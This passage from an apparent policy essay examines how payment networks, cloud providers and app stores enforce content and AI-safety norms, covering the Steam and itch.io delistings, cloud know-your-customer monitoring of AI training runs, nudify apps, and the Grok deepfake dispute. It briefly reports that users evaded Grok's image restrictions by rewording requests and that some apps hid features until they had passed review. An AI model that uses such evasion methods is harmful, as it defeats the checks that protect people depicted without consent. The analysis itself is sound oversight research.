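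Mastercard had meanwhile written rules for the whole adult industry. In 2021 it announced that banks would have to certify that sellers of adult content had effective controls. It now requires any adult site with user uploads to verify each uploader's age and identity from a government document and to review all content before publication. Uploaders must keep written consent from everyone shown. The site must resolve complaints within seven business days and send its bank a monthly report on flagged material. A bank that fails to register an adult merchant can owe up to $10,000, and if it ignores a warning, the charges eventually reach $25,000 a month.

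Many of these rules went beyond what US law required of websites. They are also fairly clear, because a site can tell whether it has checked someone's passport. But they are expensive for small sites and performers. In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the rules, arguing that they harmed people making lawful material with everyone's consent.

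### Steam and itch.io, July 2025

The second episode concerned fictional characters, so there were no performers whose identities could be checked. Steam, owned by the US company Valve, is the dominant store for PC games. itch.io, a much smaller marketplace, lets independent developers publish almost anything without prior approval. Both briefly offered *No Mercy*, a game about sexual violence, in April 2025. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualization of women and girls, then took its complaint to the payment companies.

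On July 11 the group published an open letter to PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and three other payment companies. 404 Media reports that the group urged them to stop processing payments on gaming platforms that hosted games themed around rape, incest and child sexual abuse, which meant cutting off entire stores. On July 15 Steam banned "certain kinds of adult content", and developers now had to comply with the standards of payment processors and financial institutions, according to 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*. On July 23 itch.io removed all its adult content from search and browsing, more than 20,000 titles according to Notebookcheck.

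The companies gave different accounts of who had demanded this. Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) said that the network had not evaluated any game or required any restriction, and that it allowed "all lawful purchases". When customers complained, Visa said that it did not make moral judgments about legal purchases.

Valve replied the same day in a statement published in GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025). Valve said Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly and had spoken to the processors and their acquiring banks. Valve had told the processors that its policy since 2018 was to sell games that were legal to distribute. They rejected this, citing Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand. Valve later said that in early July an acquiring bank used by PayPal had stopped handling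 all Steam purchases in some currencies.

Stripe told itch.io that Stripe's banking partners did not let it support sexually explicit content, although card networks generally allowed such content from registered merchants, according to GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025). Stevivor adds that Stripe hoped to support adult content in the future. In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io named Stripe and PayPal as the processors whose decisions it was waiting for.

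Most of these statements could be true together. Mastercard could have passed on a complaint without judging any game, and a bank could then have read the rule strictly to protect itself. But the claim that Mastercard allows all lawful purchases is hard to reconcile with a rule that forbids brand-damaging sales in addition to illegal ones.

### Why lawful games disappeared

The wording of the rule gave every company below Mastercard a reason to refuse more sales than the rule required. Suppose a store sells $100,000 worth of a disputed kind of game each year, and the acquirer and processor together keep 1 percent, or $1,000. A $200,000 fine would equal 200 years of that income. If they cannot be sure of recovering the fine from the store, they should refuse the games once the yearly chance of a fine exceeds 0.5 percent. They therefore have reason to refuse even games they believe comply with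 the rule, if they doubt that Mastercard would agree after a complaint.

itch.io had even more at stake, because a processor's departure would have affected all its developers. It explained that it was too small to "push back" and that losing PayPal would have prevented it from paying many of them. It also had more than two million product pages and could not trust developers to label them accurately. Steam approves each page before publication and could pick out particular titles. itch.io hid everything that carried an adult label and began reviewing it afterwards.

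Checkpoint Gaming's *Itch.io delists all “adult” games to keep its payment processors happy* (2025) quotes a developer whose old game vanished from search as soon as she tagged it as adult. Free games vanished too, although they required no card payment. But some reports overstated the damage. PC Gamer's *Itch.io deindexes NSFW games* later corrected its claim that the delisting had removed an award-winning game called *Consume Me*, which had been missing from search since 2018 for another reason. Customers kept access to games they had already bought.

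When itch.io published a list of forbidden themes, PC Gamer pointed out that some of them were legal. itch.io said it had drawn the list from themes that card networks prohibit, and admitted that many items could be "argued either way". Developers on itch.io had nobody at Mastercard to ask, whereas film studios could consult the Production Code's reviewers before shooting. Mastercard's rules let an acquirer request a review of a fine, but give developers no such right.

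Collective Shout's letter described a narrow group of games, but itch.io's response affected thousands of others. The group's supporters can fairly argue that no company has a duty to earn fees from games about rape, and that pressuring the payment companies got results quickly. Payment companies have also pressured Civitai, a site for sharing AI models.

Angry players used the same method for the opposite purpose, flooding Visa and Mastercard with calls. They won public statements from the networks but no change to the rule. itch.io began restoring free adult games to search on July 31. It planned to bring back paid ones more slowly, turned off Stripe for adult pages and looked for other processors. Some processors specialize in adult merchants, usually at much higher fees. A store that switches to one of them no longer has to satisfy Stripe's banks, but it still has to follow Visa's and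 Mastercard's rules because its payments run through their networks.

### When officials apply the pressure

A payment company that drops a store at a campaign group's request does not violate the First Amendment, which restrains only the government. Two court decisions limit what officials may do to get a store dropped.

In June 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard about Backpage, a classified advertising site whose adult section he blamed for sex trafficking. He asked them to stop serving the site and cited the federal money-laundering law. Both networks withdrew within days. Backpage sued, and in *Backpage v. Dart* the federal appeals court in Chicago ordered Dart to stop pressuring the networks. Judge Richard Posner wrote that an official may criticize a website but may not use legal threats to cut off its income. Dart had no authority to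 shut the site down himself and had tried to do it through companies for which Backpage was a minor customer.

The order applied only to Dart, so Visa and Mastercard could still refuse Backpage for their own reasons. Once an official has frightened a company away, a court cannot easily tell whether the company's own reasons are genuine.

The Supreme Court took up a similar case in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York, urged them to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the National Rifle Association (NRA) and similar groups. According to the NRA, she also told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, amounted to a First Amendment violation. Officials may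 try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into punishing someone else's speech. To distinguish the two, courts consider the official's words and power over the company, whether the official mentioned consequences, and whether the company understood the words as a threat.

Even so, the NRA did not win damages from Vullo. In 2025 an appeals court gave her immunity because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. These cases therefore protect against future threats more than they compensate for past ones. They would also make it risky for a regulator to approach companies the way Richard Wiley approached the networks about family viewing.

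### Have the networks lost any of their hold?

The largest antitrust case against the networks is still far from trial. In September 2024 the Justice Department sued Visa for monopolizing the debit card market. It alleges that Visa penalizes merchants and banks that send transactions over smaller networks and pays potential rivals not to compete. Visa denies this. In June 2025 Judge Koeltl refused to dismiss the suit (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He said the government had plausibly accused Visa of using its power "to break the competitive mechanism" (MLex, *Visa must face US DOJ's antitrust suit, judge rules*, 2025). The Trump administration has continued the case. Payments Dive reported in August 2026 that the parties have until January 29, 2027, to exchange evidence, and that a trial is likely in 2028.

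If the government wins its suit, debit payments could move to other networks, and one of those might accept merchants that Visa's banks refuse. The suit does not challenge rules on content, and neither does a separate class action in which merchants accused Visa and Mastercard of charging too much to process credit cards. A judge gave preliminary approval to a $38 billion settlement of the class action in June 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Visa, Mastercard US$38 billion swipe fee settlement wins U.S. judge’s approval* (2026). Lower card fees would, if anything, give stores less reason to look for another way to be paid.

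President Trump's executive order on fair banking, signed on August 7, 2025, told federal regulators to stop considering "reputation risk" when supervising banks, and to look for banks that had refused customers because of the customers' politics, religion or lawful business. Two of the regulators proposed a rule to that effect in October. In December one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, reported that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to certain lawful industries, including adult entertainment, between 2020 and 2023.

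The order gives banks less reason to fear their examiners, but Mastercard can still fine them. The order also defines the forbidden conduct as refusing lawful business for political reasons, so a bank that drops a game store to avoid a $200,000 fine can say its reason is commercial. The Fair Access to Banking Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in February 2025, would go further by forbidding the card networks themselves from shutting out lawful businesses over reputational concerns.

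Cryptocurrency lets a buyer pay a seller without an acquirer, but it has been a poor substitute for cards. Steam began accepting bitcoin in 2016 and stopped in December 2017 because of high fees and unstable prices. Stablecoins avoid the unstable prices because they are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Congress passed the GENIUS Act to regulate them in July 2025, and it takes effect no later than January 18, 2027. But most shoppers still don't hold stablecoins, and a seller who wants ordinary money has to go through an exchange and a bank. Stripe has bought Bridge, a company that handles stablecoin payments, so some stores that turn to stablecoins will still be dealing with Stripe.

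Payments straight from a bank account are a more practical alternative in some countries. Brazil's Pix and India's UPI have made them routine, so a store that sells mainly to Brazilians depends much less on Visa than one that sells mainly to Americans. Banks in these countries can still refuse a merchant, but they have no reason to apply a rule that protects Mastercard's brand to these payments.

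Legislation stalled one payment norm after 2022. The card networks agreed that year to adopt a separate merchant code for gun stores, which supporters hoped would help banks notice suspicious purchases. The networks paused the plan in March 2023 as Republican-led states moved to ban the code. California then passed a law requiring it, so the treatment of gun stores now depends on the state.

Mastercard has tightened Rule 5.12.7, the rule behind the Steam removals, since Steam removed the games. The rule's core wording and $200,000 fine were the same in the edition in force at the time, Mastercard (2025), as in the 2022 rulebook, Mastercard (2022). In June 2026, ten months after the fair banking order, Mastercard extended the rule to name AI-generated images and unauthorized synthetic likenesses of real people. Mastercard has also expanded its monitoring requirements for merchants that banks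 take on from January 2026, with a 15-day deadline for fixing problems, according to *MMP Requirements 2026*, a page from G2 Risk Solutions, which sells such monitoring.

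## Cloud computing: conditions on renting the machines that run AI

Like a card network, a cloud provider knows who its customers are but not necessarily what they are doing. It sees much more when it also hosts the AI model and handles customers' requests. Its power to enforce a safety norm therefore depends on what it sells as well as on its market share.

### How concentrated the cloud and chip markets are

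*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates of each company's share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 26 percent, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent. Oracle and Alibaba had 4 percent each, and SpaceX, which now owns the lab xAI, had 3 percent. Anthropic, Salesforce and the AI computing specialist CoreWeave had 2 percent each.

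These shares give an HHI of roughly 1,360, about the same as a market split equally among seven firms and well below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. The market has also stopped concentrating. The three largest providers' combined share rose from 61 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), but was back to about 61 percent in the 2026 figures. Amazon's share fell three percentage points in a year even though its cloud sales grew 39 percent, because the whole market grew 55 percent.

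The index overstates how many providers a frontier lab can choose from, because it covers every kind of cloud customer, including companies that only want to store files or run a website. A lab training a leading model needs tens of thousands of AI chips connected by a very fast network, which most providers cannot supply.

The chip market is far more concentrated. Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains* describes Nvidia as the predominant supplier of processing power for AI in 2024. Narechania and Sitaraman, drawing on press reports, put its share of graphics chips between 80 and 95 percent. If that range is right, Nvidia alone contributed between 6,400 and 9,025 points to the index. The range excludes the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers.

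Nvidia could refuse to sell to a buyer, but it has little control over a chip once the buyer owns it. A cloud provider keeps the machine and can cut off one customer at any time. For this reason, Heim and colleagues consider cloud access a more precise instrument than export controls on chips.

### What a provider can see on a rented machine

Companies that rent raw machines install their own software and bring their own data, and the provider, by design, normally inspects neither. The provider still collects other information, and Heim and colleagues examined how useful each kind would be for checking what a customer is doing. Names, addresses and card details help identify the customer but are fairly easy to fake. Billing records show how many chips the customer used and for how long, and the customer can hardly falsify them. Power use and traffic between machines also give clues, but a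 customer willing to accept slower computing could disguise them.

Billing records alone can set an upper limit on the size of a training run. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the customer could have performed at most

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This customer could not have passed 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which a US executive order once required reports. A customer with 20,000 chips could have, since the chips could perform up to 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations at top speed. But at 40 percent of top speed, which is realistic for training, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁵. The provider would need more information to know whether the customer had passed the threshold. A lab could also split its work among several providers so that none of them saw a suspicious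 total.

Training a large model leaves other traces. The chips work at a steady rate for weeks, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software distinguished AI workloads of ten different designs with 95 percent accuracy. However, the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, and those of real customers would be messier. Even 95 percent accuracy could be too low. If 10 of 1,000 large jobs broke a rule and the software misjudged 5 percent of each group, it would flag 9 or 10 of the jobs that broke the rule and about 50 that didn't.

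### What changes when the provider hosts the model

Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI let businesses use AI models, including models from other developers, without managing the machines. Each request passes through the cloud company's systems, which gives the company more ways to intervene.

| | Rented machines | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider can see | Customer, chips, hours, power use, network traffic | Customer, model, size of each request and, where it keeps logs, the content |
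| What it can block | An account or a set of machines | Also a single request, answer or model |
| Main blind spot | The customer's code and data | What the customer does with the answer |

Ansari used company documents from May 2026 to examine how these services add their own rules to those of the model's developer. Google checks images that customers send to Anthropic's Claude models for suspected child sexual abuse material, in addition to Anthropic's own checks. For Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and some other powerful models, it also requires customers to accept special terms and keeps their requests and the answers for 60 days, whatever the developer's own policy on keeping data. A business using Claude through Google therefore has to satisfy both companies, and one service might refuse a question that another would answer.

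Some of these controls help customers more than they restrict them. Amazon sells a filter called Guardrails, which a business can adjust to keep its own product from producing unwanted material. A business that wants such material has little reason to buy the filter. Google likewise lets customers adjust its filters for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, but not its filter for child sexual abuse material. Both companies can also limit how many requests an account makes, restrict which models it may use, or suspend it.

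Ansari rated twenty controls and found that ten could serve as primary levers when a cloud platform imposed them on its customers, but only one could when AI companies made voluntary commitments. The gatekeeper model would predict this difference. But the ratings are one researcher's judgment, and Ansari checked Amazon's documents only by keyword search.

The platform loses its advantage when customers run the model themselves. A business can rent raw machines and install an open-weight model, and its requests will never pass through the filters on Bedrock or Vertex.

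### The proposal to make providers check their customers

In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed giving cloud providers four jobs in AI regulation: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what large customers were doing, and cutting off customers that broke the rules. A provider would first list the machines it offered that were powerful enough to train a frontier model. It would check the identity of anyone who wanted to rent them, ask about the intended use, compare the answer with technical data, and investigate if the two did not match.

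Banks already do something similar to prevent money laundering, and relatively few companies can host frontier training. The proposal covered data centers that AI companies own, so labs could not avoid the rules by calling their computing internal. It also depended on other countries adopting similar rules, since labs could otherwise move their work abroad. Heim and colleagues noted that providers could also write safety conditions into their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a government.

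In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a "know-your-customer" rule that would require US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and to report foreign customers that trained large models capable of helping with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025.

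The revocation left part of the rule's legal basis in place, because the identity checks rested on an earlier order that Trump had signed the day before he left office in 2021. In May 2025 the department warned cloud companies that they might need an export license if they knew a customer was training a model for certain military or weapons purposes in countries such as China. Because this warning applies only to what a company knows, it does not oblige companies to find out much about ordinary customers, and it may even discourage nervous companies from asking.

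### Amazon and Parler

Two well-documented refusals show how this power works, although neither was about the safety of an AI model. In the first, three days after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Amazon told Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, that it would suspend Parler's account the following night. Amazon said that over several weeks it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence, and that Parler could not reliably remove such material. Apple and Google had just dropped Parler's app from their stores, and when Amazon shut off the machines, the website went down as well.

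Parler sued on January 11. It argued that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a violation, and that Amazon had conspired with Twitter to eliminate a competitor, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. Ten days later Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She found almost no evidence of an agreement between Amazon and Twitter, and the contract appeared to allow immediate suspension. Parler complained that Twitter carried violent posts too, but Amazon did not host Twitter's feed at the time and could not have suspended it. Parler dropped the federal case in March and sued in a state court.

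Antitrust law proved a weak defense against a company refusing service on its own, as the distinction between individual and joint refusals would suggest. Parler failed to get an emergency order, which did not settle every claim but left the site without the machines it rented when it most needed them.

Parler returned on February 15 through SkySilk, a small hosting company in Los Angeles, and Parler's parent company bought a cloud business in 2022. The refusal had kept Parler offline for five weeks when public interest in it was highest, but a social network can run on ordinary machines that many companies rent out. A lab that needed 50,000 linked AI chips would have far fewer suppliers to choose from. Even people who disliked Parler might worry about this power, since one company took a network with millions of users offline at about a day's notice.

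### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On August 6, 2025, the *Guardian* and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Much of the material was stored in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25, the company announced that it had stopped providing certain storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defense ministry because its review had found evidence supporting parts of the report.

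Microsoft had reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products earlier that year and found no evidence of a violation. In the second review, journalists had told it where to look. It relied on its own business records, including accounts and internal messages, and did not open the customer's files, for privacy reasons. A provider that avoids reading its customers' data can miss a serious breach of even a strict rule for years.

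The *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, more than six weeks before Microsoft announced its decision. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft had enforced its rule, but if the sources were right, the unit could continue the surveillance with another provider. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including work on cybersecurity, so it lost only part of the customer's business.

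There is no documented case of a cloud provider refusing to rent machines to an AI developer because the developer's model was dangerous or had been tested too little. The nearest examples involve people misusing hosted models. In January 2025, Microsoft disclosed a lawsuit against a group that had used stolen customer credentials to generate harmful images with OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft revoked the group's access and seized a website it used. A provider needs much less resolve to cut off intruders than to refuse a paying lab.

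The absence of refusals may mean that providers raised concerns privately, were satisfied with the labs' own precautions, or did not know about a skipped test. Even a provider that knew about one might have strong financial reasons to ignore it.

### Providers that own part of their customers

Cloud companies have invested heavily in the labs that rent their machines. *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* (Caffarra, 2024) lists Microsoft's investments in OpenAI as $1 billion in 2019, $1 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic. Caffarra argues that such deals, which lawyers structured as minority stakes to avoid merger review, let large technology companies watch potential rivals and profit if their own models fail.

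The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into these three partnerships in January 2024, and its staff published a report in January 2025. They found that the investors had received shares in the labs' revenue or profits, and rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for labs to change providers and could give the investors sensitive information about the labs' technology and business.

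Owning a stake in a lab gives a cloud provider more to lose by refusing to rent to it. For example, a provider might earn $1.5 billion a year in profit from a lab's rent and own 15 percent of the lab, which is worth $300 billion. If a suspension cut the lab's value by only 10 percent, the provider would also lose $4.5 billion on its shares, three times its annual profit from the rent.

The same rights could help an investor enforce a norm if it wanted to. A company that receives confidential reports from a lab may learn about a skipped test long before a cloud provider with no stake in the lab would. Caffarra quotes Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened the inquiry, on "aligning liability with capability and control". An investor that could be sued for ignoring what it knew would have a reason to use its influence. Without that threat, the partnerships make investors better able to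 detect violations but less willing to act on them.

A provider can also have the opposite motive, to refuse a customer because it is a competitor. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a company that sells access to an AI model and also sells an application built on it. It could give rival applications slower responses or fewer features. This would win customers for its own application, but some rivals would leave and stop paying for access. In the model, giving rivals worse service pays if

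α × m × s₀ × (1 − s₀ + s) > p × ρ × η / q

On the left, α is how much an application's quality depends on the model, m is the provider's profit margin on its own application, s₀ is that application's market share and s is each rival's share. On the right, p is the price of access, ρ is the chance that a rival takes part in the market, η measures how readily rivals leave when service worsens, and q is the quality of service they receive.

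Suppose α is 0.5, m is 10, s₀ is 0.4 and s is 0.2. The left side is then 1.6. If p is 2, ρ and q are both 0.8, and η is 0.5, the right side is 1, so the provider gains by mistreating its rivals. If η rises to 1 because rivals can easily switch, and nothing else changes, the right side is 2 and the provider no longer gains. Easy switching therefore protects customers from an abusive provider, but it also lets them escape one that is trying to enforce a reasonable safety rule.

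Besanson extends the model to cases in which a developer gives its strongest AI system only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Limiting access to a dangerous system may be prudent, but it can also give the partners an advantage that competitors cannot buy. Outsiders who see only the refusal may be unable to tell whether caution or commercial advantage was the main motive. Besanson proposes that providers disclose how they decide who gets access and when they will widen it, which would make a false safety excuse easier to spot.

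### Specialist clouds and labs' own data centers

Many of the newer providers exist because of AI. By the end of 2025 CoreWeave was earning more than $1.5 billion a quarter, up from almost nothing two years earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Its 2 percent market share in the third quarter of 2026 implies quarterly revenue of more than $3 billion. Haranas quotes a Synergy analyst who expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge. A young company with large debts and a few big customers is unlikely to refuse one of them over a safety test.

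Labs have also become less dependent on any one provider. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive computing provider until January 2025, and that November OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon. Anthropic uses machines from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A suspension by one provider would still badly disrupt either lab, because neither can move a large training run or millions of users overnight. But a provider that offends a lab now risks losing the lab's next contract to a competitor.

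A company that owns its data centers doesn't have to accept a cloud provider's conditions. xAI built its own data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, and Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for US data centers in November 2025. SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI now appear in Synergy's list of cloud providers, so some labs are gaining the power to refuse to rent to others while becoming less dependent on providers themselves. Companies that no longer need a cloud provider still need chips, so Nvidia and the few other chip designers still have leverage over them.

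Chinese companies also offer a way around that control. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, which gave Chinese developers a reason to buy from domestic suppliers. Huawei, the largest of them, announced in September 2025 that it would release new AI chips every year through 2028. According to Haranas, Alibaba has 4 percent of the world cloud market, and six other Chinese companies have about 1 percent each. None of them has to follow conditions that Amazon or Microsoft sets, although they have their own rules and government to consider.

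Governments are also funding alternatives. In February 2025, the European Union announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Humain, in May 2025 to build data centers. A government-backed cloud could impose stricter safety conditions than a private one because it doesn't have to maximize profit, but it could also ignore a private norm that conflicted with national ambitions. Most of these projects plan to buy American chips, so they add cloud providers but few chipmakers.

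### Rules that make it easier to leave

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, makes it easier to change cloud providers. Providers can require no more than two months' notice and must normally complete the transfer within 30 days. From January 12, 2027, they may not charge for switching. The law helps customers whether they are leaving by choice or because a provider is pressing them to follow a rule, but it does not require another provider to accept them. A large lab may also find the right to switch of little use if no other provider has enough spare chips.

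In July 2025 an inquiry for the UK Competition and Markets Authority concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well. It found that AWS and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40 percent of UK cloud spending and that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider each year. It recommended that the authority consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the authority impose rules on how they treat customers. The authority planned to consider this in early 2026.

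In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms. It aimed to finish in about a year. Caffarra had noted in 2024 that the first round of designations omitted cloud computing, and doubted that regulators could act fast enough to disperse power that rests on owning so many complementary assets. In the United States, the FTC began a broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024 that includes its cloud business. The agency's 2025 report on the lab partnerships was a study and did not order any company to change its contracts.

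These measures are meant to stop providers from trapping customers or favoring their own products, which the UK figures suggest is a real problem. They were not designed with safety norms in mind. As with the duty to serve that Narechania and Sitaraman favor, their effect on safety would depend on whether they let providers refuse service over unsafe conduct. Regulators could allow such refusals if the provider published its standard in advance and applied it to its own models. This would make it harder to use safety as a pretext, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to meet any condition they set for a rival lab.

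## App stores: review rules for AI apps and the laws that open phones to other stores

An app store should be one of the easier places to enforce a safety norm for AI. Apple and Google have few competitors, and they review phone apps before anyone can download them from their stores, whereas cloud providers often cannot see what their customers build.

### How review works

A developer opens an account, which costs $99 a year at Apple and $25 once at Google, and submits an app. Reviewers check it against the store's rules and either publish it or send it back with reasons. The developer can fix the problem or appeal. The store can remove a published app that breaks the rules and can expel the developer for serious violations.

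The February 2026 edition of Apple's *App Review Guidelines* sets broad rules. It bans "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and anything "just plain creepy". Developers are responsible for the chatbots in their apps and must provide a filter for objectionable material and a way for users to report it. Apps must get permission before sharing someone's personal data with "third-party AI" and may not contain hidden features.

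Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy requires developers to prevent their apps from generating prohibited material and to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Its examples of violations include nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, voice recordings that help scammers, deceptive election material and malicious code. The policy does not cover productivity apps with minor AI features, such as an email program that suggests drafts.

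These rules mostly cover what an app produces and what it does with personal data. Neither company sets a level of dangerous capability at which it would refuse a lab's model, although the labs' own frameworks include such levels.

Nearly every smartphone outside China runs either Apple's iOS or Google's Android. iPhones are somewhat more than half of the phones in use in the United States and a much smaller share worldwide. Even an equal split would give an HHI of 5,000, and that figure understates each company's power over developers because few people carry both kinds of phone. A developer that loses its iPhone customers cannot recover them by selling more Android apps. Until March 2024, the App Store was the only ordinary way to put an app on an iPhone in any country. Android has always let users install apps from elsewhere, but the European Commission found in 2018 that Google Play supplied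 more than 90 percent of Android downloads outside China.

### Apps that undress people

Both stores ban "nudify" apps, which use AI to remove the clothes from people in photographs. The Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, has repeatedly used AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist to test how well the companies enforce the ban.

In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* identified 55 apps in Google Play and 47 in the App Store that could show a woman naked or barely dressed. Both stores carried 38 of these apps, so there were 64 different apps in all. Apple said it removed 28 of them and warned other developers, and Google removed 31.

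The Tech Transparency Project then tested the top ten results for search terms such as "undress" and "face swap". In April, its *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* reported that 18 of the 46 apps in Apple's results and 20 of the 49 in Google's could undress women in images. Both stores had also sold advertisements for such apps and suggested searches that led to more of them. Apple removed 15 apps this time, and Google removed seven.

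A team from Cornell and Georgetown found a higher rate in a narrower category, face-swapping apps. The team tested 155 of them from the two stores and could make nonconsensual nudes with 109, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception.

In October, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) counted 135 apps that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy could download, with or without parental controls. The apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. These totals are a poor measure of how many people wanted to undress someone, because they include every use of each app. The average of about 41 million downloads per app suggests that many were general photo and video editors. But the ban had failed to keep nudify features out of popular products, and removed apps still worked on phones that already had them.

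One reason is that an AI app usually sends requests to a model on a remote server, so the developer can change what the model produces without submitting a new version of the app. Some developers also hide a feature until the app has passed review. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that looked like ordinary tools until someone installed them. The network was traced to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company. Apple removed 19 of its apps, according to *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (AppleInsider, 2026).

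Removal is also a weak penalty for a developer who can return under another name. Suppose an app earns $1,000 a week and its developer needs three weeks to replace it. Removal then costs the developer about $3,100, which is three weeks of lost earnings plus $99 for a new Apple account, no matter how long the original app would have stayed in the store. Card networks make it much harder to return because they share a list of banned merchants.

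The cost of repeatedly checking millions of apps probably does more to explain why the stores tolerate these apps than the fees they earn from them. The stores take up to 30 percent of what users pay, so the two companies together would have earned at most about $35 million from the January group's $117 million in lifetime revenue. Apple's sales exceed $400 billion a year, so the fees alone are unlikely to be the reason.

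Google now does some of this repeated checking. In *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Aquino, 2026), a Google executive says the company tests apps throughout their time in the store and has reviewed thousands for this kind of abuse. Developers have to give reviewers access to paid AI features, and Google may ask for evidence that the underlying model refuses to undress people in images. Apps that Google suspends for such images also lose access to its advertising and payment systems.

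Apple tightened its App Store rules on October 16, 2026, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked the company about the group's latest findings. According to *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026), developers must now prevent and remove nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and a new rule, 2.5.19, targets apps that add a feature for creating such images after review.

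The new rule also came three months after a legal threat. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reports that in July the city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps. The letters relied on California laws against helping to create such images and warned of civil penalties, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026). Apple responded that it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts. By October, Apple had both its reputation and its legal exposure to consider. Its control of the App Store was not the motive for the new rule, but it let Apple impose the rule on every developer there at once.

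### The dispute over Grok

At the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress real women and, in some cases, children. Grok is made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and also has its own app. On January 9, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until Musk had dealt with the problem, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

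MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026) quotes the senators' warning that inaction would undermine Apple's and Google's claims "in public and in court" that their app stores are safer than direct downloads. Both companies had used that argument against bills to increase competition between app stores. A company that cites safety to defend its market power has an extra reason to enforce its safety rules, or at least to appear to enforce them.

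X and Grok stayed in both Apple's and Google's stores. But Apple had acted privately, as it told the senators in a January 30 letter that NBC News later obtained. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple found that both apps violated its guidelines and demanded plans for moderating their content. It rejected a first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". After another round, it decided that X had largely fixed its violations but Grok had not, and warned that it might remove Grok. It approved a later version of Grok as substantially improved. The letter covers only Apple's actions, so it does not show whether Google made a similar threat.

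xAI restricted image editing to paying subscribers, limited the editing of real people's pictures and blocked image generation in certain countries. NBC found that users could still get around some restrictions by rewording their requests. By April, the Grok app refused requests to undress women in the Tech Transparency Project's tests on both iPhones and Android phones.

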